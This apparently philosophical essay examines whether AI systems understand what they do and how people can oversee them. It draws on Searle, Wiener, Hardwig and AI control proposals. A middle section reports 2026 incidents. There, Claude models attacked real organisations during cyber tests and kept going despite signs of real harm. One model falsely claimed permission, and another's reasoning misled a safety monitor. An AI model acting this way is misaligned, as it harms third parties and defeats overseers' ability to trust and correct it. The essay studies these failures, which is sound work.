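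For the Riemann hypothesis, knowing the answer was perhaps the smaller part of a solution's value, because mathematicians had believed the hypothesis for decades. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, from Understanding AI, quotes a March interview in which Tao said that people valued such problems partly because solving them would require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. By contrast, the Jacobian counterexample showed that people had been trying to prove something false, which is worth knowing even if nobody can explain where the map came from.

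Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile told Scientific American that the Riemann proof could complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone", but only if it is correct and people understand it. The code makes the proof easier to understand, since anyone who studies it knows in advance that the argument works. People who spent years on Masullo's approach didn't know whether it would work.

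I can't see that anyone on Thurston's side needs to deny any of this.

The practical dispute is over what to reward. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand, and Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining and refereeing. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for the Riemann hypothesis, has to settle a version of this dispute. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, which gives people time to understand a proof, but they don't cover proofs that came largely from a machine. Its president, Martin Bridson, has said that the institute hasn't decided what to do about those, according to Forshaw.

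### Does Claude understand the proof?

For Searle and Harnad, a correct proof doesn't show that Claude understands it. Someone who judges understanding by participation in a practice has more evidence, since Claude spent months working on the mathematics with Alpöge.

On an ability-based account, understanding the argument depends on what else Claude can do with it. Suggesting √X lifts is some evidence of understanding, because Claude had to see what the strategy required before the proof existed. It would be better evidence if we knew how many bad suggestions came before it.

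The rewriting is probably the best evidence of understanding so far. Deleting unused code had barely shortened the proof, so getting it down to 76,000 lines meant finding shorter ways to prove the same theorems. This should count as evidence for Wilkenfeld, who ties understanding to short representations that one can use. But Sernau and his colleagues did the rewriting together with Claude, and Lean could reject their mistakes, so it is better evidence about the people, Claude and Lean working together than about Claude alone.

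There is also some evidence that the method carries over to similar cases, and applying a method in this way is one of the abilities on Hills's list. On 29 November the organisation Axiom Math announced that it had extended the proof to the zeta functions of certain other number systems. According to Root.cz, its code relies on three outside results as axioms, and someone still has to confirm that these match the published theorems. The extension shows that the argument contains a reusable idea, but not that Claude understands that idea.

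The evidence that AI systems understand their results is weakest when it comes to explanation. Alpöge didn't trust the machine-written summary he had, and Rubinstein's guide still has its thirteen gaps after help from three AI systems. Tao observes that AI-written mathematics often covers trivial points at length and the most original ones too briefly. The models may not know which steps matter, or they may know but be bad at teaching, as some excellent mathematicians are.

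Under a model-based account, researchers would look for internal states that represent the overall strategy and guide the individual steps. Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude, so outside researchers couldn't examine it, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have published such a study. Even with access, researchers would have no obvious place to look. The original code is so long that probably no single run of the model had all of it available at once. If so, each run may have handled its own part well without any run connecting the parts, and no person or single run would have followed the proof from start to finish. The compact version makes this less of an obstacle.

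One simple test of understanding would be to ask where the proof fails when applied to a similar function that has zeros off the line. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described such a function, which has a symmetry much like zeta's. Any correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis must fail somewhere for their function, and someone who understands the proof should be able to say where. This is like asking why Euclid's method fails for the remainder-1 primes. Nobody seems to have published Claude's answer, although one could check it by substituting their function into the Lean code and seeing which step fails.

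## Whether oversight depends on the machine understanding

Mathematicians can use the Riemann hypothesis without deciding whether Claude understands the proof, because Lean has checked it. Most work people give AI systems has no check that good. If a model runs a company's computers, the people in charge have to judge how far to trust it, and they will probably trust it less if they think it doesn't understand what it is doing. Searle thought that believing a machine lacks understanding should also make people less afraid of it.

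### Searle on superintelligence

In October 2014 *The New York Review of Books* published Searle's review of *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that machines far more capable than people might destroy us. Searle argued that a computer could set out to destroy us only if it had real motives, and that these require consciousness. He held that running a program doesn't produce consciousness, so he concluded that computers rising up by themselves were "not a real danger". *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes the review's main argument.

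Searle thought computers could be dangerous, since a person could program robots to kill everyone they detected. In a passage quoted in *Searle vs Bostrom*, a discussion started by Forumite (2022), he also accepted that a computer doesn't need to be conscious to fly a plane or win at chess. But he thought consciousness mattered if people feared a malicious computer, because malice had to be conscious to be real.

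The Chinese Room supports this argument less than Searle supposed. The thought experiment was about understanding a language, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a robot might have the desires and beliefs of a dog without understanding any language. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, takes Searle to mean that computers endanger us only when people misuse them, as people can misuse nuclear reactors. Even if Searle was right that computers want nothing, the comparison is awkward, because a reactor can melt down without anyone misusing it.

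### Competence without comprehension

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, by contrast, wrote in a reply to other sceptics, which MIRI quotes, that the main concern was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". He meant decisions that achieve the objective the designers specified, which may leave out something people care about. He also expected any sufficiently capable system to protect its own existence and gather resources, because both would help it finish its task.

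He put the first problem mathematically. If a system can affect n things and its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extremes. Suppose a grower tells a system to produce as many tomatoes as possible but doesn't mention the heating bill. Once the cheap improvements run out, the system will still spend another £10,000 on heating to get one more tomato, and it could bankrupt the grower without any intent to harm.

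In 2012, faulty trading software similarly lost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. Daniel Dennett called this kind of ability "competence without comprehension". His examples include termites, which build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan of the mound. Dennett worried less about machines seizing power than about people overestimating how much machines comprehend and giving them authority they aren't competent to use.

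One can agree with Searle that computers can't think and still reject his reassurance. Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle criticised in the same review, replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that digital systems can't think or know, but he thought the pressing problem was what they could achieve anyway. Bostrom had written in a footnote that it seemed irrelevant to his concerns whether a superintelligent machine would have "true intentionality".

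Searle could answer that this describes badly designed tools, and that malice still requires a mind. That seems right, but a badly designed tool that is very good at planning could still harm people, and his argument doesn't show that such tools are impossible. Russell's reply doesn't show that capable systems will protect themselves, either. People have to test that prediction about behaviour.

### Where understanding helps an overseer

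A system can be dangerous without understanding anything, but one that understands may be easier to oversee. Instructions leave most of what people want unsaid. The grower assumed that nobody would bankrupt the business for a tomato, and a new employee would know that or ask. To follow the instruction as the grower meant it, a system has to both grasp that assumption and act on it, since it could predict what the grower would object to and spend the money anyway.

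Understanding should also help when conditions change. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, a stone falls 3.2 metres in two seconds. EQUATION would still return 19.6 metres, because its formula has the Earth's gravity built in. Someone who knows why the formula works would replace one number. The people overseeing EQUATION have to notice for themselves that its formula no longer applies, whereas they could reasonably hope that a system that understood gravity would warn them. The taxi networks fit this pattern, since the one with a good internal map handled detours much better, although its training on random routes may explain both the map and the better performance.

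People can also question an adviser who understands the reasons for a recommendation. A doctor who recommends a drug can tell you what would change her mind. If she names kidney disease, you expect her to stop the drug when a test finds it. Claude 3.5 Haiku incorrectly explained how it adds numbers, which suggests that a model's answers may not describe what happens inside it. But it matters more to an overseer whether the answers predict what the system does next.

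### The test that was not a simulation

In 2026 several Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Each test asked the model to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional network. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the break-ins mostly to the models' false belief that the real systems were part of the exercise. In September Anthropic published a longer assessment and withdrew that explanation, conceding that it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

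The most worrying run involved Claude Mythos 5. Early on, the model wrote in its reasoning that the internet might be real and that, if so, its plan would be unacceptable. In the next step it concluded that everything was simulated, partly because the systems showed the date as 2026, and it never seriously reconsidered.

Anthropic later showed the evidence from that run, one piece at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its steps. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the copies were asked a direct question and hadn't spent hours in an exercise they had been told was sealed off. But in 72% of steps the model's reasoning described what it found as part of the simulation, rather than just leaving the issue unmentioned.

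So Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence and mostly didn't, but that was only part of the problem. The researchers replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without those signs. When a line in its input stated that the system was live on the public internet, it always dropped that plan, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

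A separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests the same conclusion. Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked, it said that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

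Timing also mattered. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that placing a warning about real harm in the model's notes before the attack began cut the share of replays in which the model went ahead from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in only 5% when given explicit evidence that it was dealing with real people.

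Mythos 5 seems to have stopped acting on what it knew, much as climbers with summit fever understand storms but ignore the weather and their own turn-back time near the top. On an ability-based account, it failed to understand its situation during the run, because understanding includes using what one can recognise. On a model-based account, the answer is less certain. In 19% of the steps where the model's reasoning called the internet simulated, an experimental tool that puts a network's internal activity into words suggested that the internet was real. The tool's descriptions can be false, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence. If they are right, the model had the information and didn't use it, like the student who has Newton's law in their brain but misapplies it.

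The model's priorities were at fault as well as its understanding, since better evidence changed what it acknowledged far more than what it did. Anthropic trained another version from the same partly trained copy of the model, with more tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits, and found that version less prone to this kind of biased reasoning.

Questioning helped much more with Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, than with Mythos 5. Opus 4.7 usually recognised that it was dealing with a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In 75% of replays it answered that it had permission. When researchers asked who had given permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, Opus 4.7 always conceded that it had none. Mythos 5 sometimes admitted a small chance of real harm, but when researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of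 the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. Its reasoning also misled an AI model that Anthropic uses as a monitor. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't.

### What each account would change

If an overseer finds that a system lacks understanding, the overseer's next steps depend on which account of understanding they accept.

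| Account | How a system might fail | What the overseer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Ability-based | It does well in familiar cases but can't cope when conditions change | Use it only in conditions like those tested, and test it on long tasks and impossible ones |
| Model-based | Nothing inside it captures how the task works, or something does but has no effect on its actions | Keep checking unfamiliar cases however good its record is, and monitor its actions separately from its explanations |
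| Causal-history requirement | Nothing suitably connects it with the particular thing it is dealing with | Have a person confirm which real person, company or machine each instruction refers to |
| Experience requirement | It isn't conscious | Keep the same controls, and don't rely on pity, guilt or fear to restrain it |

The causal-history row can matter in practice. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. It would be in exactly the same state if it had instead talked with a second Alex, whom it has never met. Anyone who thinks it understands only the first Alex is judging by its history. Opus 4.7 faced a similar ambiguity when it mistook a real company for its fictional target, which had almost the same name. It could not have worked out from the name alone which company the exercise was about.

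Consciousness makes the least difference to safety. MIRI compares AI to bears, whose behaviour we can predict without knowing whether they are conscious. If an AI system were conscious, that would mainly affect how people ought to treat it.

Passing a test of understanding wouldn't justify removing the controls on a system. An embezzler understands the company's accounts better than most of the staff do, and a system that understood its overseers well would be better able to deceive them.

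### Who is responsible

After the first incidents, Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although an outside contractor had built the tests. Most writers on the subject would agree that responsibility lies among the people and companies involved, because they chose to build and run the system and could have contained it better. They would still be responsible if the machine understood what it was doing, just as an employer can be liable for a mistake by an employee who understood the job. People or companies also have to compensate the victims, because a model has no money of its own.

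A Canadian tribunal took this view in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". If the makers can't predict what a machine will do, he thought, it is unfair to blame them, so perhaps nobody is to blame. Christian List argued in 2021 that an AI system might, under certain conditions, be a responsible agent itself, as many people think a corporation can be. Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed in 2004 that artificial agents could be accountable for what they do without having mental states, in which case accountability would not require understanding.

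Matthias's gap seems smaller than he suggests, because people can be at fault for a risk they could foresee even if they couldn't foresee the particular accident. Anyone testing a model's ability to break into computers can foresee that it might reach the wrong one, though nobody could have predicted which company Opus 4.7 would break into. List may be right about some future system, but blaming a corporation doesn't excuse the directors who ran it badly, and a company that could pass the blame to its model would have less reason to contain the model.

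## The view that people cannot direct what they do not understand

A company can be legally responsible for a system that nobody there is really directing. Early writing on computers gave little hint of this danger. In her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, Ada Lovelace wrote that the machine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" but couldn't originate anything.

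Lovelace expected the engine to work out numbers nobody had ever calculated, but somebody had to know the series of operations first. The same is true of a pocket calculator, whereas a language model gets its operations from training.

### Wiener's warning

By 1960, draughts programs could, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, beat the people who had written them. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), took this as a warning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can only put out what people have put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does.

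Part of Wiener's case was about speed. He allowed that people might eventually understand anything a machine does, but the machine may finish its task long before then, too soon for their criticism to matter. An off switch doesn't solve this, because people also have to know when to use it. Wiener compared them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he can't sense his body's position. Similarly, Knight Capital's staff could have shut down their trading software at any time in 2012, but they spent much of the 45 minutes it was malfunctioning trying to work out what was wrong.

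Wiener also thought, as Russell did later, that people state their purposes badly. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, he may go bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points but sacrifice national survival, if the rules for winning don't match what people want for their country. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death.

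Either problem is manageable without the other. The owner could correct his mistake if the bottles came slowly, and he would welcome the speed if he had stated his purpose properly. Wiener therefore concluded that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be quite sure that we have given it the purpose we really want.

Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's draughts program, published a rebuttal to Wiener in *Science* later that year. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and that its conclusions are only the logical consequences of what people have supplied. That may be right, but it doesn't answer Wiener, since the ruined factory owner also gets only the consequences of his own instructions.

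Wiener also thought that complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together, a worry that is harder to assess. He pictured a clever Greek slave who dominated his less intelligent Roman master. But a slave has obvious reasons not to share his master's goals. Whether a capable AI system's goals conflict with those of the people directing it depends on its training, so intelligence alone doesn't produce the conflict.

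### Control in name only

A more general argument applies even when a machine is slow and its purpose is clear:

1. To direct something is to choose among options for reasons.
2. People who can't follow the grounds for an option can only accept or refuse it.
3. If they depend on the system, they will accept nearly everything.
4. So they control the system only in name.

Suppose a model that runs a city's water supply recommends closing one of two reservoirs. An official who can't understand the reason for the recommendation can only accept or reject it, while an engineer who can see that it depends on one algae reading can ask whether the sensor is faulty, or suggest closing the reservoir for a week while someone tests the water.

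Paul Humphreys's work on opacity raises a more serious problem than Wiener's point about delay, because more time won't help people understand a process that is essentially opaque to them. In 2009 Humphreys called the resulting problem an "anthropocentric predicament", in which people have to assess scientific methods that go beyond their own abilities. The argument doesn't depend on essential opacity, though, because an official with an hour to decide about a reservoir may be no better off than one who could never understand the reasons.

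Park, a mathematician, thinks this is already happening as institutions delegate judgement to systems they can't fully examine. A model may be right so often that an institution can't do without it, and he calls this "indispensability without intelligibility" a dangerous bargain. He expects people to get used to important decisions whose real logic they can't access, each with a fluent explanation in English, rather than to lose control dramatically.

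The power to refuse gives people some control, but Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 how little that can be. Suppose voters want to spend £100 million on schools, and spending will fall to £60 million if they reject an official's proposal. An official who wants the largest possible budget can propose £139 million. The voters will accept, because £139 million is £39 million above what they want, while £60 million is £40 million below it. If refusal would cut spending to £20 million, the official can get £179 million. Park's point about indispensability should be taken seriously because a veto protects voters less when the consequences of refusing are worse.

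The official in this example wants something the voters don't, and knows what they will accept. An AI system might have no such aim, but one with a badly stated purpose could have the same effect without anyone intending it, particularly if its training rewarded proposals that people approve.

The second step of the argument is the weakest, because "the grounds for an option" can mean either what the option would do or why it would do it. A patient who has to choose between an operation and tablets can choose for good reasons if she knows the risks, the likely benefits and how long recovery takes, even if she doesn't understand the biochemistry that makes the tablets work. The argument is much more convincing where people can't judge the consequences either, or where their only information about them comes from the system.

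John Danaher, a legal philosopher, has a different objection to decisions that nobody can follow. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he argues that public decisions are legitimate only if the people they affect can take part in them and understand them. Rule by algorithm, which he calls algocracy, threatens both conditions even when the decisions are good. He considers remedies such as human review, enhancing people's minds and pairing people with algorithms, but doubts that any would be enough. His argument doesn't show that people lose control, since a government could control its benefits software completely and still wrong a claimant by refusing her money for reasons nobody can give her.

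### We already rely on experts

People rely on others for most of what they know. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. Each relied on colleagues whose work they couldn't fully assess. Hardwig concluded that someone can have good reasons to believe something without having the evidence, if they have good reasons to think another person has it. He also thought it can be irrational to insist on thinking for oneself. If patients can sensibly direct their own treatment, and ministers their departments, without fully understanding them, it seems arbitrary to say that people can't do the same with a machine.

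Defenders of machines can add that human brains are opaque too. Nobody can read a surgeon's reasons from the firing of her neurons, and her own account of them may be wrong, as the shoppers' accounts of the stockings were. Researchers can't rerun a surgeon's decision, but they can open up a network, copy it and run it again with one thing changed. Anthropic did this when it replayed Claude Mythos 5's break-in with stronger evidence that the target was real. But outsiders mostly can't do this with frontier models, because a small number of companies hold them.

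People who think direction requires understanding reply that we trust experts for reasons that may not apply to machines.

*Experts share our interests.* A pilot wants to land safely because she is on the plane. A financial adviser on commission shares her clients' interests less, yet plenty of people rely on such advisers. A model doesn't earn commission, though the company that runs it may. Whether a model shares our interests depends on the aims training has given it, and Mythos 5's behaviour is a good reason not to assume that those aims fit ours. A model's aims are also much harder to recognise than a pilot's interest in landing safely.

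*Rival experts can question them.* This partly applies to AI, since one model can criticise another's work. But a second opinion is less useful the less independent it is. If five experts each get a certain kind of yes-or-no question wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all five will be wrong together once in 100,000 times. If the five are copies of one model that always make the same mistakes, all five will be wrong once in ten times. Models from different companies should be somewhere in between, because their training data and methods overlap. Human experts also share textbooks and fashions, so the difference between them and models is one of degree.

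*We can punish experts.* A surgeon who lies about her results can lose her licence, and knowing this helps keep her honest. A company can withdraw or retrain a model that gives bad advice, which removes every copy at once, but there is little reason to think this prospect deters the model as it deters a surgeon. Courts can still fine the company. Punishment therefore mainly deters the people responsible for the model, who may not understand it themselves.

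The most important difference seems to be that the chain of trust in Hardwig's example ends with people who have the evidence. Each part of the experiment had a physicist who understood it, even though nobody understood it all. When nobody has followed a model's reasoning, the chain ends with the model, and whether a model can have good reasons for a belief is much the same question as whether it understands anything. Lean avoids this problem for mathematics because the chain can end with a proof checker that people understand, but there is no equivalent for a recommendation about a reservoir.

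Governments faced a version of this problem long before AI. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) traces the problem in the United States to 1887, when Congress set up an expert commission to regulate the railways. Governments need expertise to deal with complicated technology, but that expertise makes it hard for courts, legislators and the public to tell what officials are doing. During deliberations on a 1984 air pollution case, Justice John Paul Stevens said, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

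Judges and legislators responded by requiring agencies to give reasons, keep records and disclose information. Judges then mostly asked whether a decision was plausible rather than correct. Caputo thinks this kept agencies lawful but became increasingly burdensome. One recent revision of an air quality standard changed a single number after three years and 700,000 public comments. He hopes AI can help by turning technical records into something overseers can question, though they would then need a way to check the AI.

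The American record supports Hardwig more than his critics, because judges have restrained experts they couldn't understand. But judges have also deferred when they got confused, and courts could order the agencies' employees to explain themselves.

### Keeping human expertise alive

One conclusion is that societies should keep training people who can understand what machines produce. Park compares mathematicians to the engineers who understand water chemistry inside an automated treatment plant. The plant rarely needs them, but when it fails in a way its designers didn't foresee, someone has to find the cause. He calls a proof a product and understanding a capacity, which people keep only by continuing to train for it. Even a country with a record of every operation ever performed would still need to train surgeons.

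He thinks the United States is letting this capacity decline. George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, Harvard cut its intake by more than half, and Chicago announced a cut of 30%. He blames a combination of budget cuts and the reasonable-sounding idea that people needn't be paid to do what machines can do, rather than a deliberate policy.

People still need experts when machines check other machines' work. When one team set an automated system to translate the 2026 disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture into Lean, Lean's libraries lacked the necessary number theory. The system filled the gap with placeholders that passed Lean's checks but proved nothing, and someone had to know enough mathematics to notice the problem.

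Money alone may not preserve this kind of expertise. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, points out that students learn mathematics largely by struggling with problems but can now get a complete solution in seconds. They may then mistake a fluent explanation for their own understanding. He suggests judging students by how they criticise and defend an argument, perhaps in oral examinations. He also expects mathematicians to become interpreters more than builders, working out what the results of an opaque process mean.

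The case for keeping experts is good even if the argument from comprehension fails, because patients are better off when some doctors understand medicine. But keeping experts helps only with reasoning that people could follow after enough training. Park himself accepts that no community of mathematicians would make people equal to a superintelligence.

### Limiting how far AI may exceed people

If people can't keep up with AI, another option is to restrict AI's capabilities. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published in November 2026, goes further. It proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because a system we can't understand may also be one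 we can't control. The limits would evolve, and developers could pass each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The educational technologist Downes (2026), in a piece with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since a strict condition can delay developers for a long time if somebody enforces it, but he has a point if developers judge for themselves whether they have met it.

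A limit also needs a measure. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = the average of −ln(p) over many tokens

perplexity = e^loss

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data, which is a perplexity of about 2.7, assuming the usual natural logarithms. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, a perplexity of 2.5, and OpenAI's recent models have losses below 0.8, a perplexity below about 2.2. Small changes in loss have come with large changes in ability. Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross agreed limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a definite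 milestone.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but criticised this one. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he explains that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. In *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports scores from Kaplan's article that show how much this leaves out. The scores are from an index of general capability that Anthropic uses.

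| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure. He adds that a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase scores when tasks are badly designed. He would combine several safeguards, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, outside auditors based at the company, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

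The forecasters Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, likewise think a perplexity limit would be good but worse than other ways of slowing development. They point out that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit.

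Anyone who accepts the argument from comprehension faces another problem, because the argument concerns the gap between what a system does and what people can follow, and no measure of capability measures that gap. KataGo is opaque although it can only play Go. Capability and the gap are still connected. According to IT之家, Kaplan concedes that better pretrained models can do more of their reasoning internally, without including it in the written reasoning that people read. Even so, Pachocki's milestone for understanding and monitoring bears more directly on control than his number does.

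### Expecting human influence to fade

Some people who accept the argument don't expect experts or limits to be enough. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence without any AI system seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to pay attention to what people want, and people will have fewer ways to make them do so.

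Each step in this process can be reasonable by the standards of whoever takes it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that regulates such companies may fall behind its rivals. In a post quoted in thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, an OpenAI employee known as roon similarly writes that it is easy to oppose handing over in principle, but that the organisations that give more of themselves to AI have been the ones that succeed.

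Unlike Wiener, Kulveit and colleagues argue that understanding wouldn't be enough to save anyone. Everyone might see what was happening and still be unable to stop it alone. Their argument is persuasive about the direction of the pressure but less so about where it ends. People would still have votes and property, and legislatures have sometimes kept arrangements that markets wouldn't, such as bans on child labour. But those protections also depend on institutions continuing to need people's support.

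### Handing over on purpose

A few people think that direction should eventually pass to machines. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that AI will succeed us. He reasoned that humanity has no single government or agreed view of how to run the world, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He suggested that we could regard AI as our offspring and be proud of it.

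Even if Sutton's premises are true, they show at most that the succession will happen. To decide whether to welcome it, people would need some idea of what the successors would be like, just as parents who are proud of their children usually know something about them.

A more modest argument for yielding to machines is that they will make better decisions. The philosopher David Estlund had already answered the same argument for rule by human experts: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Knowing better is a reason for others to listen to someone, but it does not give that person a right to rule. His reply is convincing where people disagree about what to aim for. It is less convincing in an emergency, when people hand control to whoever knows what to do, though they expect to get it back.

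Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a superintelligence should follow idealised human values, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, it would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. He did not want it to follow people's present wishes because some of them are probably wrong. An AI system built to carry out the wishes of ancient Athenian citizens for ever would have preserved slavery. Under this proposal, the system would follow human values without living people directing it. People would still face the problem of comprehension, because they would have to trust the system's account of what their wiser selves want. Yudkowsky considered letting one person look at the predicted outcome, with the power to veto it but not to change it.

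People disagree about whether AI companies are planning something like this. The blogger thezvi calls the plan to let AI systems take charge "handoverism" and opposes it, but thinks every alternative except not building superintelligence is worse or too unstable to last. Axios reported that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. Thezvi treats that report largely as an OpenAI talking point, and counts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the opponents of handing over. Jan Leike of Anthropic also disavows it. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants people to stay in control with the help of AI monitors, though he thinks people will lose control quickly on the present path.

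People who would hand control to AI systems have the greatest need to understand them well. A minister can dismiss an adviser he has misjudged, but these people would have to judge the systems correctly the first time, because they would have given up the power to dismiss them.

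## The view that people can direct by setting goals and checking results

People don't need to understand a system as well if they can still dismiss it. When a town commissions a bridge, the councillors decide where it should go, what weight it must carry and how much it may cost. Before it opens, engineers park loaded lorries on it and measure how far it sags. The councillors can't follow the designers' equations, but they remain in charge because they chose to have the bridge and can refuse to open it.

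Some people think we can direct AI systems by setting goals and checking results. On their view, whoever decides what counts as success, and can reject the result or change the goal, is in charge, even if they don't follow the steps in between.

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed this division of labour in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), published the same year as Wiener's warning. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. Licklider had tracked his own working day in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, which was the work he wanted computers to do. Once, he spent several hours calculating to put six experiments into comparable form, and then saw what he needed in a few seconds.

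Licklider could have done those hours of work himself, so handing them to a machine would save him labour without reducing his understanding. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", but conceded that machines might eventually outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking. He thought the partnership might last 10 years or 500. He had already seen automated systems in which people did only the jobs that engineers hadn't managed to automate, and he didn't count those as partnerships.

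### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats and campaigners have argued for years that weapons which choose their own targets must stay under "meaningful human control", without agreeing on what that means. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is present but isn't controlling much. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions a system must meet to be under such control.

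Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call one requirement tracking. The system has to respond to the relevant human reasons, and to the facts that bear on them, so that it would act differently if those reasons or facts were different. If a commander wouldn't attack a building with children inside, the weapon must not attack it either. Their example of a tracking failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier was detecting the snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

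The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may hold them responsible for it. The same person must be able to understand both. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody has meaningful control, even though everyone means well, because no one person understands both the weapon and their own responsibility for it.

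Tracing requires a person to understand the system's abilities and effects. A commander, for example, needs to know that a weapon can't tell a rifle from a spade, but not how its network processes images. This is much less understanding than the argument from comprehension requires, and it fits how people already deal with pilots and surgeons.

A good record isn't enough to establish tracking, since the wolf classifier had a perfect one. One also has to know what the system would do in situations that haven't come up, and with an opaque system, testers can only try some of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that designers can also simplify the situations the system faces. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under control if it has its own lane.

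Control in this sense doesn't guarantee good results. A commander satisfies both conditions even when they deliberately carry out an unlawful attack with a weapon they know can't comply with the laws of war.

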